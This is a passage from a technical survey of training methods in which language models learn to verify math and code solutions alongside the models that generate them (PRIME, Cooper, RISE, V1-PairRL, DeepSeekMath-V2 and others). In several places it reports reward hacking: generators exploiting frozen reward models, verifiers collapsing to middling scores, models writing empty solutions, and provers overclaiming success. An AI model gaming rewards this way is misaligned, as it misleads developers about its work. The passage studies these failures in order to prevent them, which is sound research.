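| Skywork-PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
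| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 72B | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

Tango's verifier had the best average among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on the two hardest sets it beat a model ten times its size. But it was well behind Skywork's verifier on the easier problems. The scores are also low in absolute terms. A harmonic mean of 37.8 implies that the verifier was right no more than 38% of the time on at least one of the two groups, flawed solutions or sound ones.

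An example in the paper's appendix shows how a verifier can earn its reward while judging steps poorly. The generator answered 1,000 to a problem whose answer is 901. Correctness is scored against the answer key, so the verifier earned full marks for rejecting the solution despite making two mistakes. It rejected a sound step because it mistook a range of values of $\log n$ for a range of values of $n$, and its own corrected count was 899.

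### PRIME: scoring every token

Tango's closest predecessor is PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built to score individual tokens without step labels. Its verifier writes no reasoning. It starts as a copy of the generator, $\pi_\phi$, and the score of a token depends on how much more probable this copy makes it than a fixed reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, does:

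$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

With PRIME's $\beta$ of 0.05, a token scores about 0.035 if the scorer gives it a probability of 60% and the reference gives it 30%. The token scores add up to a score for the whole answer, which a standard function converts into an estimated probability that the answer is right. Supervised learning moves this estimate towards the true label, which comes from an answer key or, for programs, from the share of tests passed. The scorer therefore learns to score every token from one label per answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced the method and found that adding step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

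In each round of PRIME, the generator answers 256 problems four times each. The same graded answers update both the scorer and the generator. The generator's reward combines the token scores with the outcome. After 240 rounds, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on outcomes alone. Each round took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for outcome-only training.

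*RL Tango* argues that PRIME's scores are easier to exploit because they are deterministic, and that supervised learning limits how well PRIME's scorer can reason. Its researchers ran PRIME themselves and compared it with a Tango generator trained for 300 updates. Tango averaged 49.5% on the five mathematics benchmarks and PRIME averaged 44.8%. Tango solved seven problems on AIME 2025 (23.3%) and PRIME solved four (13.3%), while the two tied on AIME 2024. The comparison can't show that training the verifier with reinforcement learning caused the difference, because Tango's verifier also writes out its reasoning and began as a different model.

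### Cooper: learning from the labels that can be trusted

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of answer keys. Programs that compare a model's answer with the key often fail to recognise a right answer in an unexpected format. The paper reports a test of one such program, Math-Verify, on 1,098 answers. Of the 360 it accepted, 96% were right, but it accepted only 63% of all the right answers, and 28% of those it rejected were right. Its labels are therefore reliable only when it accepts an answer.

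Cooper's generator gets its reward from a small reward model that reads the question, the reference answer and the generator's solution. This model is a verifier only in a limited sense, since it needs the answer in order to judge. During training, Cooper updates it on pairs of solutions. The positive example is one of the generator's current solutions that Math-Verify accepts. To make the negative example, a language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify must then reject it. The update minimises

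$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(o_{\text{pos}}) - R(o_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the right solution's score rises above the wrong one's.

Tango and PRIME train their verifiers on the generator's real mistakes, whereas Cooper trains its reward model on artificial wrong examples. If the generator finds a solution that fools Cooper's reward model, the updates never use that solution as a negative example.

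### What happened when the verifier stayed frozen

Each team also trained a generator with a verifier that it didn't update. Cooper's version had the worst result. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two small models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion.

| Source of the generator's reward | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
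| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper's updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These averages follow from the individual benchmark scores, which don't support the 38.9% that the paper prints for Qwen2.5 with the frozen reward model. After about 120 steps, the reward under the frozen model jumped to nearly its maximum while test accuracy fell, a sign that the generator had found wrong answers that scored well. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5. But Cooper beat plain Math-Verify by only half a point on either language model, so the updates mostly fixed a problem that the learned reward had introduced.

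The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark did not predict the collapse. The model scored 89.4% on VerifyBench, a test of answer checking, before the generator exploited it. The updated version stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how a verifier will handle answers that a generator has learned to produce because they score well.

PRIME provides the most direct evidence of staleness. Cui and colleagues trained a scorer on 500,000 extra answers from other models, then froze it in one run and kept updating it in another. The frozen scorer started out accurate but got worse as the generator trained, while the updated one improved, and so did its generator's results. The scorer that began as a copy of the generator and learned only from current answers did better still. The frozen scorer may have declined because the generator's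 answers became unfamiliar or because the generator learned to exploit errors in the scores, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how such exploitation can happen. Systems usually credit each step with the sum of all later rewards, so scoring errors accumulate, and the generator can gain from steps that the scorer overrates. Tango and PRIME both add up rewards in this way.

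Tango's test used 1.5-billion-parameter models on a simple task, joining the last letters of the words in a list, where software can produce the correct steps. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for 20 updates and finished below plain GRPO. This verifier had received only brief training on the output format and was inaccurate from the start, so the result shows the harm a poor verifier does but gives little evidence about staleness. When the researchers froze the generator instead, the verifier improved for a while and then levelled off, probably because it had no new kinds of solution to learn from.

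The damage was worst in Cooper, partly because the generator's only reward was the reward model's score. In Tango and PRIME, the generator also earned reward for matching the answer key, which limits what it can gain by exploiting the verifier.

### What the answer key leaves untested

Every question in these experiments had a known answer, so the developers could have trained the generator without a verifier, as they did for their baselines. None of them trained a generator on questions without known answers using only the verifier's judgments, and Cooper's reward model could not be used that way. Training the verifier against known answers also rewards it for accepting flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

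The experiments also don't measure whether the verifier kept its advantage as the generator improved. *RL Tango* reports that the verifier's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers accepted, rose steadily on the training data. But F1 also rises when the generator is right more often, even if the verifier doesn't change. For example, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has an F1 of 0.82 when the generator is right 40% of the time and 0.92 when it is right 75% of the time. Results on the letter-joining task suggest that some of the improvement was real, since the co-trained verifier's F1 rose there on both steps and verdicts while the frozen verifier's changed only slightly.

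All these models had at most 7 billion parameters and were weak even for their time. *RL Tango* lists AIME 2024 scores of 26.7% for its generator and 56.7% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The results may not hold for stronger generators, whose errors are likely to be subtler.

Later work on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, still relies on outside scores. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a critic trained alongside the agent gives it advice, but the critic's instructions include the task's official score and require it to base its advice strictly on that score.

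### What large developers disclose

Cui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading developers relied mainly on checkable outcomes and had not yet shown much progress with step-by-step rewards. The clearest report of updating a verifier at large scale is *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a model with roughly a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 compares pairs of its own responses against written criteria, and the rankings become its reward, so the same model writes the responses and judges them.

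K2 first learns to act as a critic from examples of preferred responses. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on the model's current answers to questions with checkable results. According to Kimi's announcement, this is meant to improve the critic's accuracy on the latest version of the model.

This method assumes that skill at judging mathematics or code carries over to essays and advice, which the smaller experiments did not test. Moonshot says it does carry over, but its description of the method gives no accuracy figures for the critic and no comparison with a frozen critic. K2 won 85% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark and ranked first among open models on a public leaderboard in July 2025, but many other parts of its training could explain those results. Moonshot also gave the critic separate criteria meant to prevent reward hacking, so it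 did not rely only on updating the critic to keep its judgements sound.

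## Does rewarding a model for checking its own answers make it better?

Experiments smaller than Kimi K2's use mathematics and programming problems with known answers, so they can measure how accurately a model judges its own work. A single model solves a problem, then judges whether its solution is right. Both the solution and the judgement are graded against the known answer, and the model earns a reward for each. RL Tango used separate models for solving and checking. When one model does both, practice at checking might also improve its answers.

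### How RISE works

RISE follows this design closely. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used RISE to train three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,523 mathematics problems.

In each round the model writes eight solutions to every problem in the batch. Software compares each final answer with the key and gives the solution a score:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, in a box} \\ -0.5 & \text{wrong answer, in a box} \\ -1 & \text{no box} \end{cases}$$

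The box marks the final answer so that the software can find it. RISE then picks some of the solutions, by default 128 for every 1,024 problems, and puts each into a new prompt with the problem and the scoring rules. The model must criticise the solution and predict the score the software gave it. If the solution earned −0.5, for example, a boxed prediction of −0.5 earns 1, and any other boxed prediction earns −0.5.

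A single PPO update then trains the model on one batch containing both the solutions and the judgements. The model always judges solutions it has just written. Liu and colleagues also tried training it to judge a fixed set of solutions written earlier by a fully trained generator. That model solved problems about as well but judged its own solutions much less accurately.

### How four other designs differ

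The extra network that GRPO drops from PPO, called the value function, could have served as a rough verifier after training. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, recover this ability with RL^V, which adds a second objective to any method that lacks a value function:

$$J = J_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, J_{\text{verify}}$$

$J_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reward objective. $J_{\text{verify}}$ rises as the model gives more probability to "Yes" after a right solution and to "No" after a wrong one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. The second term is supervised learning, so the model earns no reward for its verdict and writes no reasoning before it. The probability of "Yes" then serves as the solution's score.

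*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check its work within its answer. The model writes a solution, checks it, and tries again if the check finds a mistake. The researchers first taught three models this pattern by imitation, with between 3,100 and 4,600 examples each, and then used reinforcement learning. They compared two reward schemes. One gave +1 or −1 for every solution and every check, and the other rewarded only the last solution.

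V1-PairRL has the model judge two solutions side by side. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, argue that a score for a single solution has no fixed scale. In one of their examples, a model gave the top mark of 10 to 12 of its 16 programs, although only four of the 16 were right. V1-PairRL therefore asks for a score for each program in a pair and rescales it to a number $v$ between 0 and 1. Tests determine whether each program is right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$), and the reward for judging is

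$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{I}\big(|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the score is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise.

SVR also rewards calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often the model is right. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, train a model to end each attempt with a verdict and a probability $c$ that its answer is correct. In use, the model keeps revising, for up to ten attempts, until the verdict is "Correct" and $c$ is at least 0.85. The reward for judging a complete attempt is

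$$r = 0.5\,\big[1-(c-y)^2\big] + \begin{cases} 0.3\,c & \text{verdict ``Correct'', answer right} \\ -0.8\,c & \text{verdict ``Correct'', answer wrong} \\ 0.2 & \text{verdict ``Incorrect'', answer wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the first term alone, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is right, but the other terms change that. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model calls it correct, the expected reward is highest at $c = 2.1p - 0.8$, limited to between 0 and 1. The best confidence to state is therefore 88% for an answer that is 80% likely to be right, and 46% for one that is 60% likely. This pushes stated confidence toward 0 or 1, which helps a stopping rule but makes the confidence less accurate as a probability.

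### Two ways to earn the reward without checking

Singh and colleagues describe two ways joint training can collapse. In one, the "safe bet," the verifier gives every solution a middling score. Without the 0.2 threshold, the reward for one solution would be $1-|v-y|$, so a score of 0.5 would earn 0.5 whether the solution was right or wrong. Suppose a pair contains one right and one wrong program and the model can't tell them apart. Guessing which is right earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 0.5. The middling score never earns 0, but a model that always gives it has stopped distinguishing good programs from bad. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing while a confident guess still averages 0.5, so the model does better by guessing. A version that judged one program at a time needed the same threshold, because without it the quality of the solutions collapsed.

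The other failure is that the model can learn to write empty solutions. If it earns reward for judging pairs in which both programs are wrong, it can make judging easier by writing blank or obviously broken programs. On a problem it can't solve, this doesn't lower its reward for the solution, because every wrong program earns 0. The judging reward directly changes only how the model judges, so it probably affects the solutions through the parameters that the two roles share. V1-PairRL prevents this failure by training on a pair only if at least one of the programs passes the tests. As a result, the model gets no practice at judging when all its programs are wrong.

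### Small gains in answer accuracy

Rewarding models for checking their answers, as well as for the answers themselves, raised answer accuracy in most cases, but usually only slightly. The table compares models trained with both rewards to models rewarded for answers alone. Each percentage is an average over several mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between systems, so percentages are comparable only within a row.

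| System | Model | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% |
| RISE | Qwen2.5, 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| RISE | Qwen2.5, 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| S2R | Qwen2, 7B | 44.1% | 44.2% |
| S2R | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 62.4% | 62.0% |
| S2R | Llama 3.1, 8B | 40.3% | 38.2% |
| SVR | Qwen3.5, 2B | 52.8% | 56.3% |

S2R's best-known result is a rise from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500, but all of that gain came from the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning began. The starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, and the instruction-trained version of the same model scores 83.2%. After the imitation stage, reinforcement learning added an average of 1.5 to 3.6 points across the seven benchmarks, and rewarding each check was no better than rewarding only the last solution.

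SVR gained more, and its advantage depended on stopping at the right time. When the researchers made the trained model answer after a fixed number of attempts, the best average was 45.0%, because later attempts often replaced right answers with wrong ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at least one of the model's ten attempts was right 92.5% of the time, but its tenth answer was right only 73.6% of the time.

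V1-PairRL trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems. The model's single-attempt accuracy was 2.9 and 2.7 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests. The comparison is fair because both methods generated eight outputs per problem. Ordinary training used all eight for solutions, while V1-PairRL used four for solutions and four for judgements.

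RL^V, tested mainly on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, beat its baseline by 4 points on MATH-500 when each model sampled 512 solutions per problem. That gain includes the benefit of a better verifier choosing among the solutions. With GRPO, raising $\lambda$, the weight given to verification, eventually hurt the solver. The verifier's accuracy rose from about 50% to 80%, while the share of problems solved fell from about 54% to 35%. A related method, which compares each solution with the average of the others for the same problem, handled the trade-off better. Its verifier improved just as much, and its solver did best when $\lambda$ was about 1.

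### Gains in judging, and what they are worth

Measured accuracy at judging rose much more, with RISE taking the smallest model from 26.8% to 74.5%. But these figures depend heavily on how often the model solves the problems correctly. The 1.5-billion-parameter RISE model solved only 2.9% of the AIME 2024 problems and judged its solutions correctly 85.0% of the time. A verifier that rejected every solution would have been right about 97% of the time.

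The last column of the next table shows how well a verifier would do if it gave every answer on a benchmark the same verdict, using whichever verdict was correct more often. These figures assume that every wrong answer was in a box, so the true ones could be a little lower.

| Model | Answers only | RISE | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26.8% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| 3B | 35.8% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
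| 7B | 46.6% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

On average, RISE was about as accurate as a verifier that gives every solution the same verdict. Part of its gain over the ordinary models came from no longer accepting almost every solution, as their low scores suggest they did. The evidence of real skill comes from MATH-500, whose problems resemble the training problems. The three RISE models judged 75.9%, 81.0% and 83.8% of solutions correctly there, compared with 54.6%, 64.3% and 74.8% for a constant verdict. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest RISE model was less accurate than a constant verdict, at 48.6% against 65.4%.

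Sareen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. A verifier that always gave the same verdict would score 50%, so RL^V's 80% is a substantial gain. Ma and colleagues found that both of S2R's reward schemes made its checks more accurate, and that the one rewarding every check raised overall accuracy more.

Singh and colleagues tested how well the verifier selects from 16 programs. V1-PairRL scored 53.9% on the older LiveCodeBench set when it chose by comparing pairs, while the version that learned to judge programs one at a time scored 47.4%. However, when the ordinary model also chose by comparing pairs, V1-PairRL led it by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench, not much more than its lead without any selection. Most of its advantage there seems to come from writing better programs.

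SVR's verification reward made its stated confidence only slightly more accurate. The average squared difference between stated confidence and the truth fell from 0.288 to 0.271, which is still worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always stating 50%. SVR stopped early on 86.3% of problems, each time with a stated confidence of at least 85%, but only about 65% of those answers were right.

### Training a model only to check

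In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps. One copy was rewarded only for right answers, and the other only for correctly judging its own current solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average answer length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

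| Model | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, verdicts only | Tokens, answers only | Tokens, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The two copies were about equally accurate, and the copy that learned only to judge wrote much shorter answers. Learning to answer, by contrast, barely improved the smallest model's ability to judge.

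One possible explanation is that ordinary training achieved little here and so was easy to match. The main comparison doesn't include an untrained model, but another test in the paper does, using a majority vote among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers. In that test, the untrained model scored 52.2% on MATH-500, the copy trained on answers 54.2% and the copy trained on verdicts 55.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% on MATH-500 without further training, while the copy that Chen and colleagues trained on answers scored 70.9%. The two teams sampled answers differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on answers helped little.

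Answer length may have affected the results too. On AIME 2024, the largest model trained on answers wrote 7,053 tokens on average, with a limit of 10,240, so some of its attempts probably hit the limit. Singh and colleagues noticed the same problem in their experiments, where reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning and the limit often cut answers short, especially for the ordinary baseline. But length can't fully explain the results, because the 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers did better on AMC 2023 (65.3% against 59.7%) and AIME 2025 (18.1% against 11.7%).

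Chen and colleagues think the model learned to notice its own errors while working. To test this, they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes. Each model then continued from the flawed opening. The model trained on verdicts reached the right answer more often than the others, while training on answers barely helped. This is good evidence that the model can recover from errors, although mistakes inserted by another model may be easier to spot than its own.

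Judging answers may also train a model to solve problems. An obvious way to judge an answer without the answer key is to solve the problem again and compare, so rewarding correct verdicts indirectly rewards correct solutions. The results fit this explanation as well as the one about noticing errors, and both may be true.

The researchers then combined the two rewards. Alternating between solving and judging phases gave averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes. Mixing both in each update, as RISE does, gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%, so the largest model did worse than when trained on answers alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, alternating was no better than training on verdicts only. The researchers say they haven't tested larger models, or subjects such as planning.

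### Do the models check, or just solve the problem again?

Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on MATH-500. In "problem-solving" verification, the model solves the problem again and compares the answers. In "confirmative" verification, it checks its existing answer without solving the problem again, for instance by substituting a solution back into the equation. The last column of the table is the share of right answers accepted divided by the false accept rate. As in the worked example earlier, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio.

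| Model | Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Solve again | 87.3% | 67.0% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Check only | 77.3% | 78.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2, 7B | Solve again | 90.2% | 67.4% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2, 7B | Check only | 76.2% | 70.1% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Solve again | 91.2% | 56.7% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Check only | 82.8% | 68.0% | 2.6 |

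These rates cover the first check in each attempt. Over all checks, solving the problem again was more accurate than checking the answer directly (73–80% compared with 58–66%). But it let more wrong answers through, probably because a model tends to repeat its mistake when it solves a problem again. Direct checking was the better filter for two of the three models, and S2R's training examples use only that method. However, Ma and colleagues found that existing models tended to solve the problem again even when instructed not to.

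RL^V gives the clearest sign that a verifier can have a skill other than solving the problem again, because its verifier answers "Yes" or "No" without writing any reasoning. Such a verifier could do fairly well by recognising hard problems, which the model usually gets wrong, but that wouldn't help it choose between several answers to the same problem. RL^V's verifier could also choose between answers. When Sareen and colleagues used it to weight the votes for solutions from the original, untrained model, accuracy was 5 points higher than with a simple majority vote.

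RISE gives an example of a better check. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model trained on answers alone proposed 222 and checked that it is divisible by 2 and 3, which shows only that it is a multiple of 6. The RISE model proposed 2,220 and checked that it ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3.

### Judging other models' solutions

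The experiment with the original model's solutions also shows that RL^V's verifier can judge work it wasn't trained on, but both versions began as the same model. Chen and colleagues went further and tested their models on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the percentage of those solutions each model judged correctly.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on answers | Trained on verdicts |
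|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training each model to judge its own solutions made it better at judging another model's. But the advantage over training on answers shrank from 16 points to less than one as the models got larger. The other model is also a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so its mistakes may resemble those the verifiers saw in training.

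Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. After training on mathematics, RL^V beat its baseline by more than 10 points on graduate-level physics questions when it voted among 512 solutions. S2R raised the accuracy of its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 40.8% to 50.9% on a test of reasoning about code, and from 61.1% to 90.8% on multi-step common-sense questions, though the standard instruction-trained version already scored 81.2% on the common-sense questions. All these tests have answers that software can grade. For written proofs, no answer key can show whether a model's analysis of its own argument is right.

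## How are proof graders trained with their provers when there is no answer key?

A problem that asks for a proof usually has no final answer to compare with a key, so the reward has to come from grading the proof itself. DeepSeek's developers found that models trained only on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws, so the models were hardly better at checking proofs than at writing them. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, released in November 2025, describes how they tried to train a better verifier. Mathematicians graded a limited set of proofs, and the developers trained a verifier to reproduce those grades. The verifier's grades then became the reward for a proof generator. In later rounds, the verifier also labelled its own new training data.

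### Learning to mark from experts

The developers collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so the developers prompted it to revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

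The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the marking rules, but no model solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults and then gives a score $s'$. If the experts' mark is $s$, its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains both the analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts marked 0 earns half the reward.

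### The right score for the wrong reason

This reward does not depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the experts marked it 0. A verifier that misses this error, objects to a valid induction instead and scores the proof 0 still earns full reward. Such a verifier would later mislead the generator, which revises its proofs in response to these analyses and would try to repair sound steps.

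Current models often reject flawed proofs without correctly identifying the errors. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to locate the errors in 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. Across eleven models, the rejection rate was on average 12.3 percentage points lower when the reasons also had to agree with the experts'.

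DeepSeek's remedy is meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults a verifier reports are real and justify its score. Experts marked a set of the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the developers trained a meta-verifier to predict those marks, using the same format and score rewards as before. Its mark then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

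Because the factors in the reward are multiplied together, a verifier that invents a fault can lose its whole reward even if its score is right. The developers trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert marks, so one model learned to judge both proofs and analyses of proofs.

On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Both quality figures come from the meta-verifier, the same model whose high ratings were rewarded in training. Some of the gain may therefore come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly, and DeepSeek reports no expert grades that would show how much the analyses really improved.

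Kong and colleagues provide independent evidence from a 35-billion-parameter verifier, which they trained without a generator, adding one component at a time. Their meta-verifier's task was easier than that of DeepSeek's because it could compare each analysis with an expert's. The percentages come from 94 proofs not used to train the verifier.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
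|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| With eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the reasons raised the rejection rate by about five points, which on a set this small is a few proofs at most. The training data mattered more. Most of the extra expert-marked proofs contained errors, and the verifier became too harsh, as RL Tango's verifier did when most solutions were wrong. To rebalance the data, the researchers had models repair their flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that other models had approved.

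### What the generator earns

In the simplest version of DeepSeek's method, the generator's reward is the verifier's mark for its proof. But when the developers asked the generator to write a proof and then assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. The full version therefore rewards the self-assessment too. The generator writes a proof $Y$ and an analysis $Z$ that ends in its own score $s'$. The verifier marks the proof, giving $R_Y = s$, and judges the quality of the analysis, giving $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$:

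$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

The next table shows the reward for several outcomes, assuming that the format is correct and, unless the table gives a range, that an analysis with the right score gets full marks.

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
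| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof earns nothing if the generator claims it is correct and up to 0.24 if the generator reports the failure. The best strategy is to find and fix faults before answering, because only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full reward. The prompt includes the marking rules and states that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

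Admitting failure earns a high reward only if the generator can identify the error. Suppose the generator assigns its proof a 30% chance of being right but can't find an error, and a vague admission of failure would get an $R_{\text{meta}}$ of 0.3. Claiming success adds an expected $0.24 \times 0.3 = 0.072$ to the reward, while admitting failure adds $0.24 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.050$, so the generator does better by claiming success even though the proof is probably wrong.

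All of this also depends on the verifier's marks being right. If the verifier misses a flaw, a wrong proof with a confident self-assessment earns the full reward.

Developers alternate between training the verifier and the proof generator, which both descend from the same model. In each round, they first train the verifier with GRPO. They then copy it and train the copy as the generator, using the verifier's scores. Finally, they train one model on filtered outputs to do both jobs, and that model becomes the next round's verifier.

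### How the verifier labels its own training data

To keep up, the verifier needs marked examples of the generator's latest errors. Experts supplied these at first, with several of the verifier's analyses beside each proof to point them to possible faults. The developers noticed that more analyses made it likelier that one would expose a real flaw, and that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. They then automated the work:

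1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. Each analysis that reports a fault receives $m$ meta-checks, and it counts as valid if most of them confirm the fault.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis reports a genuine fault, the label is 1. Otherwise the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

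In the last two training rounds this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

DeepSeek doesn't publish its values for $n$, $m$ and $k$, so this example of how the steps work together uses 16 analyses, five meta-checks and a threshold of two. It assumes that each analysis finds a real flaw 20% of the time and reports a nonexistent fault in a sound proof 15% of the time. It also assumes that each meta-check is right 80% of the time, which makes a majority of five right 94% of the time, and that every analysis reporting a fault gives the same score.

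| Outcome | Flawed proof | Sound proof |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as flawed | 83% | 1% |
| Discarded or sent to an expert | 13% | 12% |
| Labelled as correct | 4% | 87% |

Without the meta-checks, 72% of sound proofs would collect two or more invented faults and be labeled flawed. Even with the meta-checks, running 64 analyses with the same threshold of two would mislabel 11% of sound proofs, so the threshold $k$ has to rise with the number of analyses $n$.

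The procedure treats a proof whose flaw the verifier never notices exactly like a sound one. In the example, it labels 87% of such proofs as correct, which can cause the prover and verifier to start drifting together.

DeepSeek's only evidence that the automatic labels match expert judgement is one sentence reporting that the two aligned well in quality checks. The sentence gives no agreement rate or number of proofs checked. The difficulty of those proofs matters too, because a sample of mostly obvious errors would show high agreement even if the labels handled subtle ones poorly.

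Other teams get their labels from outside the verifier. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets them by combining agreement among several language models with human audits. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels individual steps using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Training on these labels raised a small verifier's accuracy on steps from 48.2% to 74.7%.

### Can enough passes find every flaw?

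Repeated checking is also how the finished system decides whether to trust a proof. DeepSeek's search accepts a proof only when all 64 verification passes approve it. If one pass has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, and the passes are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is

$$0.8^{64} \approx 0.0000006$$

or less than one in a million. The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that each pass catches half of all flaws 40% of the time and never catches the other half. A single pass still finds 20% of flaws on average, but 64 passes miss half of them.

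Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, studied the rule that rejects a proof if any grading pass finds a flaw. Majority voting, the usual alternative, barely improved accuracy in their tests because it misses flaws that only a few passes catch. If each pass independently has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of 11 passes catches it 91% of the time, but a majority catches it only 1% of the time.

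They compared three ways of arranging the passes:

- Simple pessimistic verification repeats the same check of the whole proof.
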